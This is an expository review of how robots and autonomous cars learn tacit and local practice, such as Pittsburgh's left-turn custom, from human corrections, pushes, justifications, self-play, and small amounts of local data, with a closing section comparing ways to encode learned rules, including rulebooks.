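| Fitting a ring on a peg (Robosuite) | Program | 48,000 of 200,000 | 51% | 49,000 of 200,000 | 35% |

These figures are the number of steps under the supervisor's control, not the number of separate takeovers. The session with a human supervisor took 12 minutes. A clone trained on 20,000 steps of human driving never completed a route.

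With a program supervising, the full method succeeded on 81% of driving routes. The success rate was 36% when the policy was trained only to copy the supervisor's action in the predicted situations, without contrasting it with the rejected action.

All the tests were in simulation, and the human participants were five students. The method also assumes that the supervisor always knows the best correction.

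For use on real roads, Cai and colleagues suggest a simpler forecast that assumes all other traffic stays still. In simulation it performed almost as well, at 78%. But it would mislead at a Pittsburgh junction, where the oncoming car is stationary when the light changes. The forecast would show that car staying there, so the turn would look clear whether or not the oncoming driver meant to yield.

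### Training a driving policy on takeovers

Companies that test automated cars routinely record takeovers. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *TakeAD* that academic researchers have hardly explored how to use these data, because none are openly available. The team therefore produced takeovers in a simulator, with a rule-based driving program as the expert. The program had access to the exact position of every road user. It took control for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed from the policy's by more than a set amount.

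In each round of training, the policy first learned to imitate the expert's recoveries, then learned to prefer the expert's action to its own. Each round used roughly 6,000 to 8,600 new samples. After repeated rounds, the share of test routes completed on time and without violations rose from 25% to 41%, compared with 83% for the expert program.

After a single round, imitation alone reached 30%, preferences alone 33%, and the two together 35%. Liu and colleagues explain that imitation makes good actions more likely but does little to suppress bad ones. The trained policy drove much better than before but was slightly worse at predicting recorded paths, with its average error rising from 0.87 to 0.91 metres.

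Takeovers did not fix the inertia problem, in which a car trained to imitate human drivers stops and never moves again. The researchers added a rule that applies the accelerator for one second if the car has been still for 2.5 seconds with nothing in front of it. In Pittsburgh, other drivers might take that movement to mean the car was going ahead.

### A push as evidence

A person working beside a robot arm can correct it by pushing it. Most robots treat a push as a disturbance, giving way and then returning to their original path. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating it as evidence about the reward function. If a person pushes down on an arm that is carrying a mug, the robot should update its reward function to favor carrying the mug lower, and keep it low for the rest of the trip.

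The robot first works out what path the push implies, by bending its planned path smoothly in the direction of the force. It then updates its reward weights w:

w ← w + α(features of the bent path − features of the planned path),

where α sets the size of the step. This has the same form as the maximum-entropy update for learning from demonstrations, with the bent path in place of the demonstration. If the height feature adds up to 6 along the planned path and 4 along the bent one, and α is 0.1, the weight on height falls by 0.2. The robot then replans with the new weights.

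Ten people tried this on a real arm carrying a cup. They had to make the arm keep the cup upright, stay near the table or avoid a laptop. The learning arm required significantly less force and less pushing time than an arm that returned to its original path. Participants rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other arm, but did not find it any easier to predict.

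However, a push is imprecise. Someone who pushes the arm down may also tilt the mug. If the tilt feature rises from 1 to 1.5, the same update adds 0.05 to its weight, and the robot learns to favor tilting. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues call this unintended learning in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021). They propose updating only the feature that the person most probably meant to correct.

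Both methods need engineers to list the relevant features in advance, which is a serious limit for tacit skills. If a machinist pushed a tool back because of a vibration that wasn't on the list, the robot would attribute the push to a listed feature, such as speed or distance. The 2017 study didn't test this, because the researchers chose each goal and showed it to the participants beforehand.

### Robots that improve through correction

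*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines human corrections with trial and error on real robot arms. The system starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and a classifier that recognises from camera images whether the task is complete. The robot then practises, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to succeed more often. A person watches and takes over with a hand-held controller when the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it can't undo. The person steps in often at first and less as the robot improves.

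| Task | Training time | Success, cloning | Success, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting part of a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

The clones learned from the same amount of human data as HIL-SERL. Across all the tasks, they averaged 50% success and 9.6 seconds per attempt, while HIL-SERL averaged 100% and 5.4 seconds. The training times include the robot's own practice, so the person was in control for only part of that time.

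Luo and colleagues found that short, specific corrections worked best. If a person often takes over for a long stretch and finishes the job, the software overestimates how promising the robot's earlier position was. They used no live corrections when training a robot to knock a block out of a tower with a whip, because the movement was too fast for corrections to be practical.

HIL-SERL's reward depends almost entirely on whether the robot completes the task. That works for inserting a memory card, which is either in its slot or not. But if a workshop's custom concerns how people do a job, such as easing off before a tool wears, this reward does nothing to preserve it. As the robot gets faster with practice, it could lose the custom even with a perfect success rate.

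Other projects use corrections to improve large general-purpose models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. *π*0.6* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, introduced RECAP, a method in which one network estimates how well an attempt is likely to turn out. The software marks each action as better or worse than that estimate, and the model that controls the robot receives the mark as an extra input. This lets the robot learn from its poor attempts without imitating them. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP for humanoid robots in shops and trains them on their own attempts, remote-controlled demonstrations and human corrections.

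*ReF-HIL* (2026) trained a robot arm on five real tasks, each starting from 20 demonstrations, and measured how often the arm succeeded and how much human help it needed. According to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), such systems still have to learn each task from start to finish by reinforcement learning, and their designers have not explicitly addressed changes in what the cameras see.

### When the supervisor does nothing

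Supervisors sometimes let a breach of local custom pass, so treating everything they allowed as approved can teach a car the wrong lesson. Suppose a car breaks a custom in 50 of 1,000 crossings, and the supervisor steps in 10 of those times. Treating the other 990 crossings as approved labels 40 breaches as good. Those 40 are only about 4% of the approvals, but they are four out of five breaches, so the car learns that breaking the custom is usually acceptable.

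The more reliably a supervisor reacts to breaches, the more informative their silence is. In this example, any given crossing has a 5% chance of being a breach. Silence lowers that chance only to about 4% if the supervisor reacts to one breach in five, but to about 0.5% if they react to nine in ten.

Human-gated DAgger and Predictive Preference Learning avoid the false labels by recording lessons only while the supervisor is in control. HIL-SERL uses the robot's unsupervised steps but evaluates them with a classifier. Neither approach corrects the 40 breaches that the supervisor let pass. To find those, engineers could ask experienced local drivers to review a random sample of the silent crossings. A sample of 200 would contain about eight breaches, which implies about 40 in total, though by chance the estimate could range from about 15 to 65.

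Fatigue makes the absence of a takeover even less informative. If a car commits 50 breaches and a tired supervisor catches one in ten instead of one in five, takeovers fall from 10 to 5 although the car drives the same. A developer who measures progress by counting takeovers would think the car had improved twofold. Cai and colleagues describe constant monitoring as a significant mental burden and designed their on-screen forecast partly to reduce it, but a 12-minute session can't show how a supervisor performs after several hours. Developers could measure the effect of fatigue by showing supervisors recordings with known breaches at the start and end of a shift.

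**Late reactions** cause the correction to label the wrong decisions. If the car makes ten decisions a second, a supervisor who takes one second to react misses ten of them. Human-gated DAgger then teaches the car how to get out of a bad turn but doesn't label the decision to start it. Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognise and react to danger. The Pittsburgh left is difficult for the same reason. An oncoming car lets the left-turning driver go first by waiting about a second after the light turns green. By the time a supervisor notices that an autonomous car hasn't waited, it is too late to yield, and braking in the middle of the junction would only confuse people.

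Supervisors may also **intervene when driving is unsafe but not when it is discourteous**. A car that sets off promptly on green and denies someone the Pittsburgh left breaks the custom but endangers no one, provided the other driver sees it coming. The program that supervised training for Liu and colleagues would not have intervened, since it reacted only to collision risks and large steering differences. The network that supervised driving for Cai and colleagues also took over when the car was too slow, so it might have penalised a courteous wait. Their human participants could intervene over driving they merely disliked, but had instructions to put safety first.

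Engineers could give supervisors a separate button to flag the car's bad manners without taking control. Like a takeover, a press would come late, but reviewers could look back through the recording to find where the car should have acted differently.

### Asking people why

A takeover alone doesn't show whether the car was dangerous, illegal or rude, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the person who took over. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested a limited form of this in a car-racing game. They trained a simulator on recordings of the game, and a person drove in it for about five minutes, deliberately including mistakes. A person then compared pairs of short clips, saying whether each was safe and, if both were, which was better.

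The reason for rejecting a clip affects how strongly the software learns from the choice. If the person rejected a clip because the car drove onto the grass, the software set the target probability of preferring the other clip to 1. For any other reason, it set the target to 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of about 1.1 meets the 0.75 target, but no finite difference meets a target of 1, so training keeps widening the reward difference between safe and unsafe clips.

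After 500 comparisons, the car trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone. It slowed down for turns and scored lower overall than the best version trained without reasons. Giving reasons added less than a second to each comparison, which took about eight seconds.

When a second person judged the same clips, the two disagreed on about 2% of pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of pairs in which both were safe. Many of the disagreements concerned awkward or borderline driving. They agreed much more readily about leaving the road, which is easy to describe, than about what makes one safe drive better than another.

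People chose their reasons from a fixed list, with a default option for any reason not on it. Preferences based on tacit knowledge would mostly fall under the default, which had less weight than the safety reason in this experiment. A Pittsburgh driver who preferred the car that waited would also have to choose the default, unless the list included "broke a local custom."

Letting people speak freely would allow more, but how much it helps depends on the kind of tacit knowledge. People can share relational knowledge, such as what the courier knows about the sticking gate, as soon as somebody asks. When a machinist says "it sounded wrong", engineers learn that they need to fit a microphone, but not what the wrong sound is like. Saying "too high" while pushing a robot would make clear which feature the push was meant to correct. A driver who says "he was letting me go" identifies the convention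 but not how long a hesitation counts as an offer. In such cases, explanations can direct the machine's attention while demonstrations and corrections supply the details.

Explanations can also be wrong, as Polanyi's cyclist shows. A driver who reports seeing a nod may have reacted instead to the other car not moving. Engineers can check explanations against recordings. If a driver says they turn when the other driver nods, but only 30 of their 100 recorded turns followed a nod, the driver must also be using another cue.

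A more general test is to train two models to predict the same driver's choices in new recordings, one using only the cues the driver named and the other using everything the sensors recorded. If the first is right 85% of the time and the second 95%, the explanation has probably left something out, although the extra cues may correlate with the driver's choices without causing them. Engineers can then show the driver the crossings that only the second model predicted correctly and ask again for an explanation. Some of the missing knowledge may turn out to be relational after all.

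## Carrying a skill to a new place

When an autonomous car moves to another city, much of its skill still applies. Its brakes work as before, and a pedestrian who steps off the kerb is in the same danger. The car has to relearn other things, which come from different sources.

| What differs | Example | How the car can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Road layout | Narrow lanes, unfamiliar roundabouts | A map |
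| Written rules | Whether cars may turn right at a red light | The traffic code |
| Preferences | How closely drivers like to follow | Watching local drivers |
| Conventions | Who goes first where the written rule is vague or ignored | Watching local drivers |

### Why nobody can deduce a convention

Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road. If both drivers keep to their left, or both to their right, they pass safely. Otherwise they crash. A mirror image of the scene swaps left and right but leaves the distances, the speeds and the damage from a crash unchanged, so a calculation based only on those quantities gives no reason to prefer either side. An engineer who knew everything about cars, roads and what people want would still not know which side people drive on in an unfamiliar country.

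The argument holds even if one solution is better than the other. The Pittsburgh left and the legal rule give each driver different payoffs, but either is stable once everyone expects it, so a newcomer can't tell from the payoffs alone which one a city follows. The newcomer has to be told or, if nobody has written the practice down, watch other drivers.

A machine that already knows the possible customs may need only a little local evidence to tell which one applies. Suppose that driving on the left and on the right seem equally likely beforehand, and that 99% of drivers keep to the customary side of the road. After seeing one car, an observer can be 99% sure of the custom. A second car on the same side raises this to 99.99%.

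### Self-play with a few observations

One way to find the alternatives is *self-play*, which trains a policy in simulation with copies of itself as the other agents. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, tried this with ten simulated agents moving around a grid. Each agent could see only what was nearby. It gained 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall.

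The researchers repeated the training 20 times. In some runs the agents all came to drive on the left, and in others on the right. Both kinds of group did well, but an agent scored worse when the researchers moved it into a group that drove on the other side.

Next, they showed an agent in training a few examples of how the group it would join behaved. Each example paired a situation s with the action a that a group member took. Training then maximised

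(reward in self-play) + λ Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the examples and λ, set to 1, controls how much they count. Twenty examples, two from each of the ten agents, were enough to lead training to the right convention. A policy that only cloned the same examples drove badly. Twenty examples can't teach an agent to reach goals and avoid collisions, but self-play can, so the examples only had to settle which side to drive on.

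Added examples can steer training toward a particular convention because conventions reinforce themselves. Early in training, a slight tendency to drive on the left makes driving on the left safer for everyone else, so the tendency grows. A convention's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which training ends at that convention. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes the added examples as enlarging that basin. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved a version of this for two-player games in which following a convention becomes more attractive the more consistently the other player follows it.

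Forcing agents to match the examples can create false conventions. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and score a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Normally the only stable outcomes are all A and all B. But if the software forces one agent to choose A, the other four can settle on B, a split that no real group would have had. The researchers suggest gradually reducing λ to zero to avoid this, although a constant λ caused no trouble in their games.

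In the second game, a "speaker" had to use 20 meaningless symbols to tell a "listener" which of three landmarks to go to. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so identifying one code takes almost 13 bits of information, compared with one bit for which side of the road to drive on. Cloning alone was enough for the speaker, which only had to match landmarks to symbols, but it failed for the listener, which also had to navigate to the landmark.

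In the third game, two agents could collect plants worth 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 points each. An agent that stepped on the stag alone earned nothing, so it gained nothing by hunting while its partner was still gathering plants. Agents trained through self-play never learned to hunt in any run, but they often did when given a moderate number of examples from agents that hunted. Some local practices depend on similar trust. A car practising with copies of itself may never learn that it can rely on an oncoming driver to yield, even in a city where people rely on this every day.

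In these experiments, the agents joined groups of other trained programs. Each group had a single stable convention, and the agents had no reason to depart from it. On real roads, two drivers at a junction may both want to go first, and some drivers in any city ignore the local custom. Lerer and Peysakhovich left conflicting interests to future work.

### Road rules that emerge in simulation

*Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020) suggests that engineers could let road rules emerge in simulation instead of programming them in. The researchers rewarded simulated cars for reaching their destinations quickly and penalised them for collisions and for leaving the road. Each car sensed its surroundings by measuring distances in many directions, and the researchers deleted some of these measurements at random.

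The cars came to follow several familiar rules, such as keeping to lanes and using traffic signals. At a junction copied from a real city, they left in the order they had arrived about 85% of the time. They kept a safe distance from the vehicle ahead 98.45% of the time, compared with 99.56% for human drivers in recordings.

These rules emerged because they helped cars cope with crowded roads and poor sensors. A lone car did not need traffic signals, and cars violated them less often as traffic became denser. When there were few cars at a junction, they drove around it as if it were a roundabout, and lanes formed only when there were more cars. Lanes also became clearer when a quarter or half of the distance measurements were missing, though training went poorly when three quarters were missing.

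But self-play did not settle what the signals meant. The simulated traffic light gave each car one of three numbers instead of a colour. To plot the results, the researchers watched each trained policy and worked out which numbers it treated as red, yellow and green. The numbers can be matched to the colours in six ways, and a car that had learned the wrong match could stop on green and go on red.

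The highway experiment had a similar outcome. Faster cars gathered in the right-hand lane, which kept slower ones from blocking them. The cars had learned a useful rule, but following it would annoy and endanger drivers on American highways, where the fast lane is on the left.

The cars also learned to slow down near pedestrians on a crosswalk. Unlike the choice of fast lane, this habit has no equally good opposite, so a car could take it to any city. Both studies support the argument that cars can discover the kind of rule traffic needs through self-play, but must get the local version from another source.

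### Refitting twelve weights

Real drivers also differ by degree, such as in how closely they follow one another. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hongliang Lu and colleagues, describes a method for adjusting autonomous vehicles to these differences with little local data. The method separates what most drivers have in common from what varies between countries.

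The method starts from a reward for each step,

r(s, a) = Φ(s, a)·w,

where Φ is a list of 12 numbers describing the step and w is a list of 12 weights. The value of an action is the sum of all the rewards that follow it, with each later step counting for 10% less than the one before. Because the weights stay the same throughout, they can come outside the sum:

Q(s, a) = E[Σ 0.9ᵗ Φ(sₜ, aₜ)·w] = E[Σ 0.9ᵗ Φ(sₜ, aₜ)]·w = Ψ(s, a)·w.

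Here E means the average over what might happen next. Ψ predicts the consequences of an action, and w sets how much each consequence matters.

For example, a car behind a slower one can close up or hang back. Suppose closing up leads to 5 units of progress and 4 units of closeness, while hanging back leads to 4 and 1. If progress has a weight of 1 and closeness a weight of −0.2, closing up is worth 5 − 0.8 = 4.2 and hanging back 4 − 0.2 = 3.8, so the car closes up. If local drivers dislike closeness more, with a weight of −0.5, the values become 3 and 3.5, so the car hangs back. The predicted consequences of each action stay the same. In the actual method, a neural network produces the 12 numbers, which don't have labels like "progress" and "closeness".

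Lu and colleagues applied the method in three steps:

1. Set all 12 weights to 1 and train the network Ψ on the full set of German motorway recordings.
2. Freeze Ψ.
3. Refit the weights on 1.33% of the Chinese recordings or 2.2% of the American ones.

The network receives the car's speed, acceleration and time to collision in eight directions, at four consecutive moments. *Time to collision* is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if they kept their current speeds. The network then outputs the car's next acceleration, forwards and sideways.

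Refitting needs little data because there are only 12 weights. If the percentages refer to distance driven, the local samples covered about 87 km in China and 111 km in the United States.

The next table gives the error in reproducing the local pattern of times to collision. The "local model" is a separate neural network trained only on recordings from the destination country.

| Move | Not adapted | Adapted | Local model, 80% of local data | Local model, 30% of local data |
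|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany to China | 5.5 s | 1.8 s | 2.4 s | 8.0 s |
| Germany to the US | 5.3 s | 0.42 s | 3.4 s | 11.4 s |

Drivers changed lanes in 32% of the Chinese trajectories and 29% of the American ones, and the adapted model also reproduced these rates. A local model trained on 5% of the data gave rates of 53% and 56%.

The adapted model and the local model were different kinds of network, so the adapted model may have done better because of its design rather than its training on German data. Training the same design from scratch on Chinese data would show how much the German data helped.

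When the researchers compared driving styles in the United States, adaptation reduced the error in speed from 2.3 to 0.09 metres per second but slightly increased the error in acceleration, from 0.40 to 0.46 metres per second squared.

Freezing Ψ is a bigger concern for local practice, because it assumes that countries differ in what drivers want and not in what happens when they act. When a car closes up behind another, the driver ahead may move over in one country and stay put in another. A network trained in Germany will keep predicting the German response, and changing the weights can't fully correct that. Conventions consist largely of such expectations about other people, so freezing Ψ prevents the method from learning much of what a newcomer needs to know.

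### Driving culture or traffic jams?

Lu and colleagues define driving culture as an informal, collective pattern of behaviour among local drivers that goes beyond traffic regulations. They found large differences between recordings from Germany, China and the United States. Most cars in the German recordings travelled at 15 to 45 metres per second (54 to 162 km/h), while speeds in the Chinese and American recordings were mostly below 25 metres per second (90 km/h). Times to collision were most often around 12 or 30 seconds in China, and around 17 or 35 seconds in the United States.

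However, these figures may reflect congestion as much as culture. The researchers sorted the drivers in each country by speed and acceleration into three equal groups, labelled conservative, moderate and aggressive. The conservative group averaged 2.3 metres per second in China and 3.1 in the United States, or about 8 and 11 km/h. Drivers don't go that slowly on an open motorway out of caution, and a German driver in the same congestion would also be classed as conservative. The paper that introduced the Chinese recordings describes their use in "typical congestion scenarios".

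Comparing drivers in equally dense traffic would help separate the two explanations. If the differences disappeared, it would mean the 12 weights had captured road conditions. A car using those weights might then drive too timidly once the jam cleared.

Even real differences on a motorway would be weak evidence about other local practices. Motorways have no junctions, oncoming drivers or people on foot, so drivers rarely face the situations in which they most need to agree on who goes first. The researchers call for tests in other settings and cultures, and note that their method may fall short in places with no local data.

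### Practising on a map of the new city

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, take up that harder case. Their method, NOMAD, adapts a policy to a new city without any recordings of its drivers. For a move from Boston to Singapore, it works as follows:

1. Train a policy by behavioural cloning on recordings from Boston.
2. Build a simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density.
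3. Fill the simulated streets with copies of the policy, each with its own starting point and goal.
4. Improve the policy by self-play. A car gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.

Such a simple reward could produce cars that reach their goals by driving in ways no person would. Training therefore also penalises the policy for dropping actions that were likely under the Boston policy. The policy can still lose a Boston habit that would take the car off the road in Singapore, but the penalty tends to preserve the rest.

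Wang and colleagues tested the result on nine-second scenes from Singapore. Success meant reaching the goal in time. They measured realism by comparing the simulated driving with recordings of Singapore drivers, using a score explained in a later section.

| Policy | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned in Boston, not adapted | 42% | 0.68 |
| Cloned from 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55% | 0.70 |
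| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |
| Recorded human driving, replayed in the simulator | 88% | 0.81 |

The ranges for NOMAD cover versions of the policy saved at different points in training, some more successful and others more realistic. The replayed human driving misses some goals, presumably because the simulator rounds each movement to one of a fixed set.

The researchers also tried leaving out parts of the method. A policy trained by self-play in Singapore, without starting from the Boston policy, reached its goals almost every time but drove less realistically. Extra self-play on Boston's roads improved performance in Singapore much less than self-play on Singapore's map. A policy trained on Singapore recordings and then improved by self-play did only modestly better than NOMAD.

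The failure rate fell from 57.7% to 7.7%, mostly because cars left the road less often. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, which accounts for about 70% of the drop. Most of the rest came from fewer cars running out of time.

### Does NOMAD refute the argument?

NOMAD seems to show that a car can learn a city's ways without watching anyone, although the map it was given already included the most obvious convention, which side of the road to drive on. Traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore. In a test of the reverse move, from Singapore to Boston, the unadapted Singapore policy kept left and hit an oncoming car. After practising on the Boston map, the cars kept right, but they learned this from the traffic directions the mapmakers had recorded rather than from the shape of the roads.

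The main test would also miss many mismatched conventions, because the same policy controlled every moving vehicle. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's grid, agents that drove on the opposite side from another group still did well among copies of themselves. They had problems only when they met agents with a different convention.

NOMAD could carry a custom to a city that doesn't have it. Some Boston drivers make the Pittsburgh left, turning ahead of oncoming traffic as the light goes green, and a policy cloned from them might learn to rely on oncoming cars to yield. In Singapore, where cars drive on the left, the equivalent would be a right turn. If every simulated car followed the custom, it would cause no crashes, and self-play would provide no training signal to correct it.

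Wang and colleagues acknowledge that local driving culture and social conventions remain hard to capture from a map. Their realism score doesn't directly measure signalling, use of the horn or courtesy gestures, although these may affect the recorded paths, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining gap in realism, from 0.77 to 0.81, is due to convention.

The study suggests that convention matters less when a car moves to a new city than one might expect. By its measure, cars can get around Singapore fairly well with a map, the direction of traffic and some practice. Lu and colleagues' results fit the prediction that a little local data can help a lot, but they mostly concern speeds and gaps, which may reflect preferences or congestion rather than convention. Neither study tests whether a car can learn an unwritten convention from a few observations of real drivers.

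A better test would use two cities with similar roads but different driving customs. Researchers could train one policy on the new city's map alone and another on the map plus a few dozen recorded encounters, then place both among simulated drivers who follow the local custom. If the argument is right, the second policy should do better mainly in encounters where the custom matters.

### Reading the driver's handbook

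Some local knowledge is already written down. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes LLaDA, a system that looks up the local traffic code and changes a driving plan to fit it, without any training on local driving.

Suppose a driver from California is about to turn right at a red light in New York City, and someone honks. LLaDA receives the driver's plan, a description of the scene and a note about the honking. A language model, GPT-4, picks out one or two keywords, and the software finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them. GPT-4 then uses these paragraphs to revise the plan. The new plan is not to turn on red unless a sign allows it, since New York City generally forbids turning on red.

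The researchers asked 24 people to judge LLaDA's advice in eight cases. In about 70% of the answers, people said the advice strictly followed local law, and in 83% they said it was very or extremely helpful. LLaDA's effect on automated planning was much smaller. When a planner trained in Singapore was tested on recordings from Boston, adding LLaDA reduced the average distance from the human driver's path from 0.63 to 0.62 metres and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%.

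The advice can also be wrong. When an emergency vehicle approaches from behind on a German highway, drivers have to open a corridor between the leftmost lane and the others, so anyone in the leftmost lane should move left. LLaDA's advice was to move right. The system was too slow to control a car directly and depended on accurate descriptions of the scene.

Newer models may improve speed and accuracy, but a traffic code still doesn't contain unwritten customs. Where custom and law conflict, as with the Pittsburgh left, a car that relies on the handbook will wrongly predict what other drivers will do. The honk in the New York example is more promising, because it comes from a local driver and shows that the car has done something unexpected. LLaDA responds to the honk by consulting the written rules. A system that collected such reactions over many junctions could also use them to detect unwritten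 rules.

### How companies enter new cities

Companies expanding abroad still collect local driving data. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, began in Tokyo with human drivers. It planned to use 25 cars to map parts of the city and learn about its roads and driving patterns, according to Reuters' *Waymo to begin data collection in Tokyo with driver-operated test rides* (2025). Drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu would cover seven central wards, according to The Robot Report (2025). In a later Waymo announcement, Ichiro Kawanabe, chairman of the taxi-app company GO and a director of Nihon Kotsu, said the purpose was to provide the driving data needed to adapt the system to Tokyo.

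Waymo's cars now drive themselves in Tokyo under the supervision of Nihon Kotsu staff. Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*, published in September 2026, sets out plans to carry the public in 2027 if regulators approve. It doesn't report how much local data the system needed.

The British company Wayve relies more on generalisation. Its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that a single model drove in 90 cities in 90 days, under human supervision and without fine-tuning for any region. Wayve (2026) put the total at more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan by February 2026.

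Although the model was not fine-tuned for each city, its training data already included some local data from most of them. It had learned from Wayve's recordings in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, and from other companies' data. Of the first 90 cities, Wayve had a little outside data for 47% and none at all for 14%, or about 13 cities. Even in those 13, the model could have learned national conventions from recordings elsewhere in the same country. The post shows that the model could attempt to drive in these cities, but it doesn't report how often supervisors took over or show how well the model followed local customs.

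Wayve has given more detail about entering new countries, and trade publications have reported its figures:

| Destination | Local data | Reported result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | Performance lagged at first | EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* |
| United States | 100 hours | Fivefold improvement | EV Magazine |
| United States | 500 hours over eight weeks | Close to performance in the UK | Autonomous Vehicle International |
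| Japan | 1% of data | Performance doubled within a month | EVMagz |
| Japan | 2% of data | Consistent performance across the markets tested | EVMagz |

UKTN (2025) notes that the improvement in Japan was measured on an internal company metric, so outsiders can't tell how much of it concerns local practice. Wayve's percentages also aren't comparable with those of Lu and colleagues, who used 1.33% of a set of Chinese recordings. Wayve's seem to be local data's share of its whole training set. If that set contained 100,000 hours, for example, 1% would be 1,000 hours.

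A car could learn which side of the road Americans drive on in its first minute, so most of those 500 hours must have served other purposes. How much it can learn about a particular custom depends on how often the custom comes up. If a relevant encounter occurs once every 10 hours, 500 hours will contain about 50. If the other driver yields in 40 of them, the true share is probably between 67% and 89%, which is enough to establish that the custom exists. But a rarer custom may not appear in the recordings. Engineers would learn more about it by asking local drivers where and when it happens, and recording at those places and times, than by collecting more hours of ordinary driving.

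## Ways to encode learned practice

After engineers record a custom, they have to encode it in a form that a car can act on. The Pittsburgh left could be stored in the weights of a neural network, a term of a cost function, a ranked list of rules or a note on a map. The form determines whether anyone can check what the car has learned, and how much work it takes to switch the custom off in a city that doesn't have it.

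| Form | Where it comes from | Can a person read it? | Changing it for one city | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network weights | Training on demonstrations, comparisons or corrections | No | Retrain, or add the city as an input | Odd behaviour with no visible cause |
| Weighted cost | Weights inferred from people's choices | Partly, if the terms have names | Refit the weights | Enough of a small benefit outweighs a serious harm |
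| Ordered rules | Experts write them, and data can set thresholds | Yes | Rank or add rules | A trivial breach of a high rule outweighs a bad breach of a lower one |
| Constraints or logic formulas | Software looks for limits that demonstrators respected | Yes, if they are short | Re-estimate or delete them | Coincidences look like rules |
| Map annotations | Averages over many drivers at one spot | Yes, spot by spot | Collect local traffic data | They go out of date and omit the reasons |
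| Text for a language model | People write it, or a model summarises examples | Yes | Edit the text | It leaves out timing and subtle cues |

### Weights and costs

A policy cloned from Pittsburgh drivers stores the local custom of yielding in the same weights as the rest of its driving. Engineers can only find out whether the car yields by running it, and they can't remove the custom without retraining. Giving the network the city's name as an extra input makes it easier to switch between local customs, but still doesn't show when the car will yield. If the network has learned to rely on a false cue, such as the other car's headlights, an engineer inspecting the weights won't notice.

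A weighted cost is a reward function with the signs reversed, and it may have only a few terms. Suppose the oncoming car's penalty is 1 unit for each second of delay and 4 units for not letting a waiting driver turn first. Letting the driver turn takes 3 seconds, which adds 3 units, while going first adds 4, so the car waits. For a city without the custom, engineers change the 4 to 0.

The weakness of a weighted cost is that a large enough gain on one factor can always make up for a loss on another. Suppose the automated car is now the one turning, each second of delay adds 1 unit, a crash adds 10,000 units, and turning first carries a 0.1% risk of a crash. That risk adds 10 units, so the car will turn first whenever doing so saves more than 10 seconds. Raising the crash penalty to 1,000,000 units raises that threshold to 1,000 seconds, but then even a risk of one in 100,000 counts as much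 as 10 seconds of delay, and the car may become too timid to turn at all.

### Ranking the rules

Ranking the rules avoids this trade-off. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used on its cars. The paper cites the "Massachusetts left", Boston's name for the same custom, as an example of the local driving culture a car must fit in with.

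Each rule in a *rulebook* scores every possible outcome. The score is 0 if the outcome complies with the rule and increases with the severity of the breach. A rule for a 45 km/h speed limit might count the seconds the car spends above it, so a car that has to speed to avoid something worse will do so as briefly as possible. Some rules rank above others, and some pairs of rules have no ranking. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less.

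For example, three rules could score how an oncoming car behaves when the light turns green. *Safety* is the number of seconds by which any gap between vehicles falls short of a safe minimum. *Custom* is 1 if the car does not let the first waiting driver turn and 0 otherwise. *Progress* is the delay in seconds.

| What the oncoming car does | Safety | Custom | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes at once | 0 | 1 | 0 |
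| Lets one car turn | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Lets two cars turn | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If safety ranks first, custom second and progress third, all three options tie on safety, and custom rules out going at once. Letting one car turn allows more progress than letting two, so the car lets one turn, as a courteous Pittsburgh driver would. If progress ranks above custom, the car goes at once. If custom and progress are not ranked against each other, letting one car turn is still better than letting two, but neither is better or worse than going at once, so the car's designers have to make that choice.

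Now suppose a truck is coming up fast from behind, so that waiting would leave a gap one second too short. Both waiting options then score 1 on safety, so the car goes at once under all three versions.

Censi and colleagues tested different priority orders for the rules of a planner that had to pass a stationary vehicle. When keeping clear of obstacles ranked above staying in lane, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. With the ranking reversed, the path stayed in the lane and passed closer to the vehicle.

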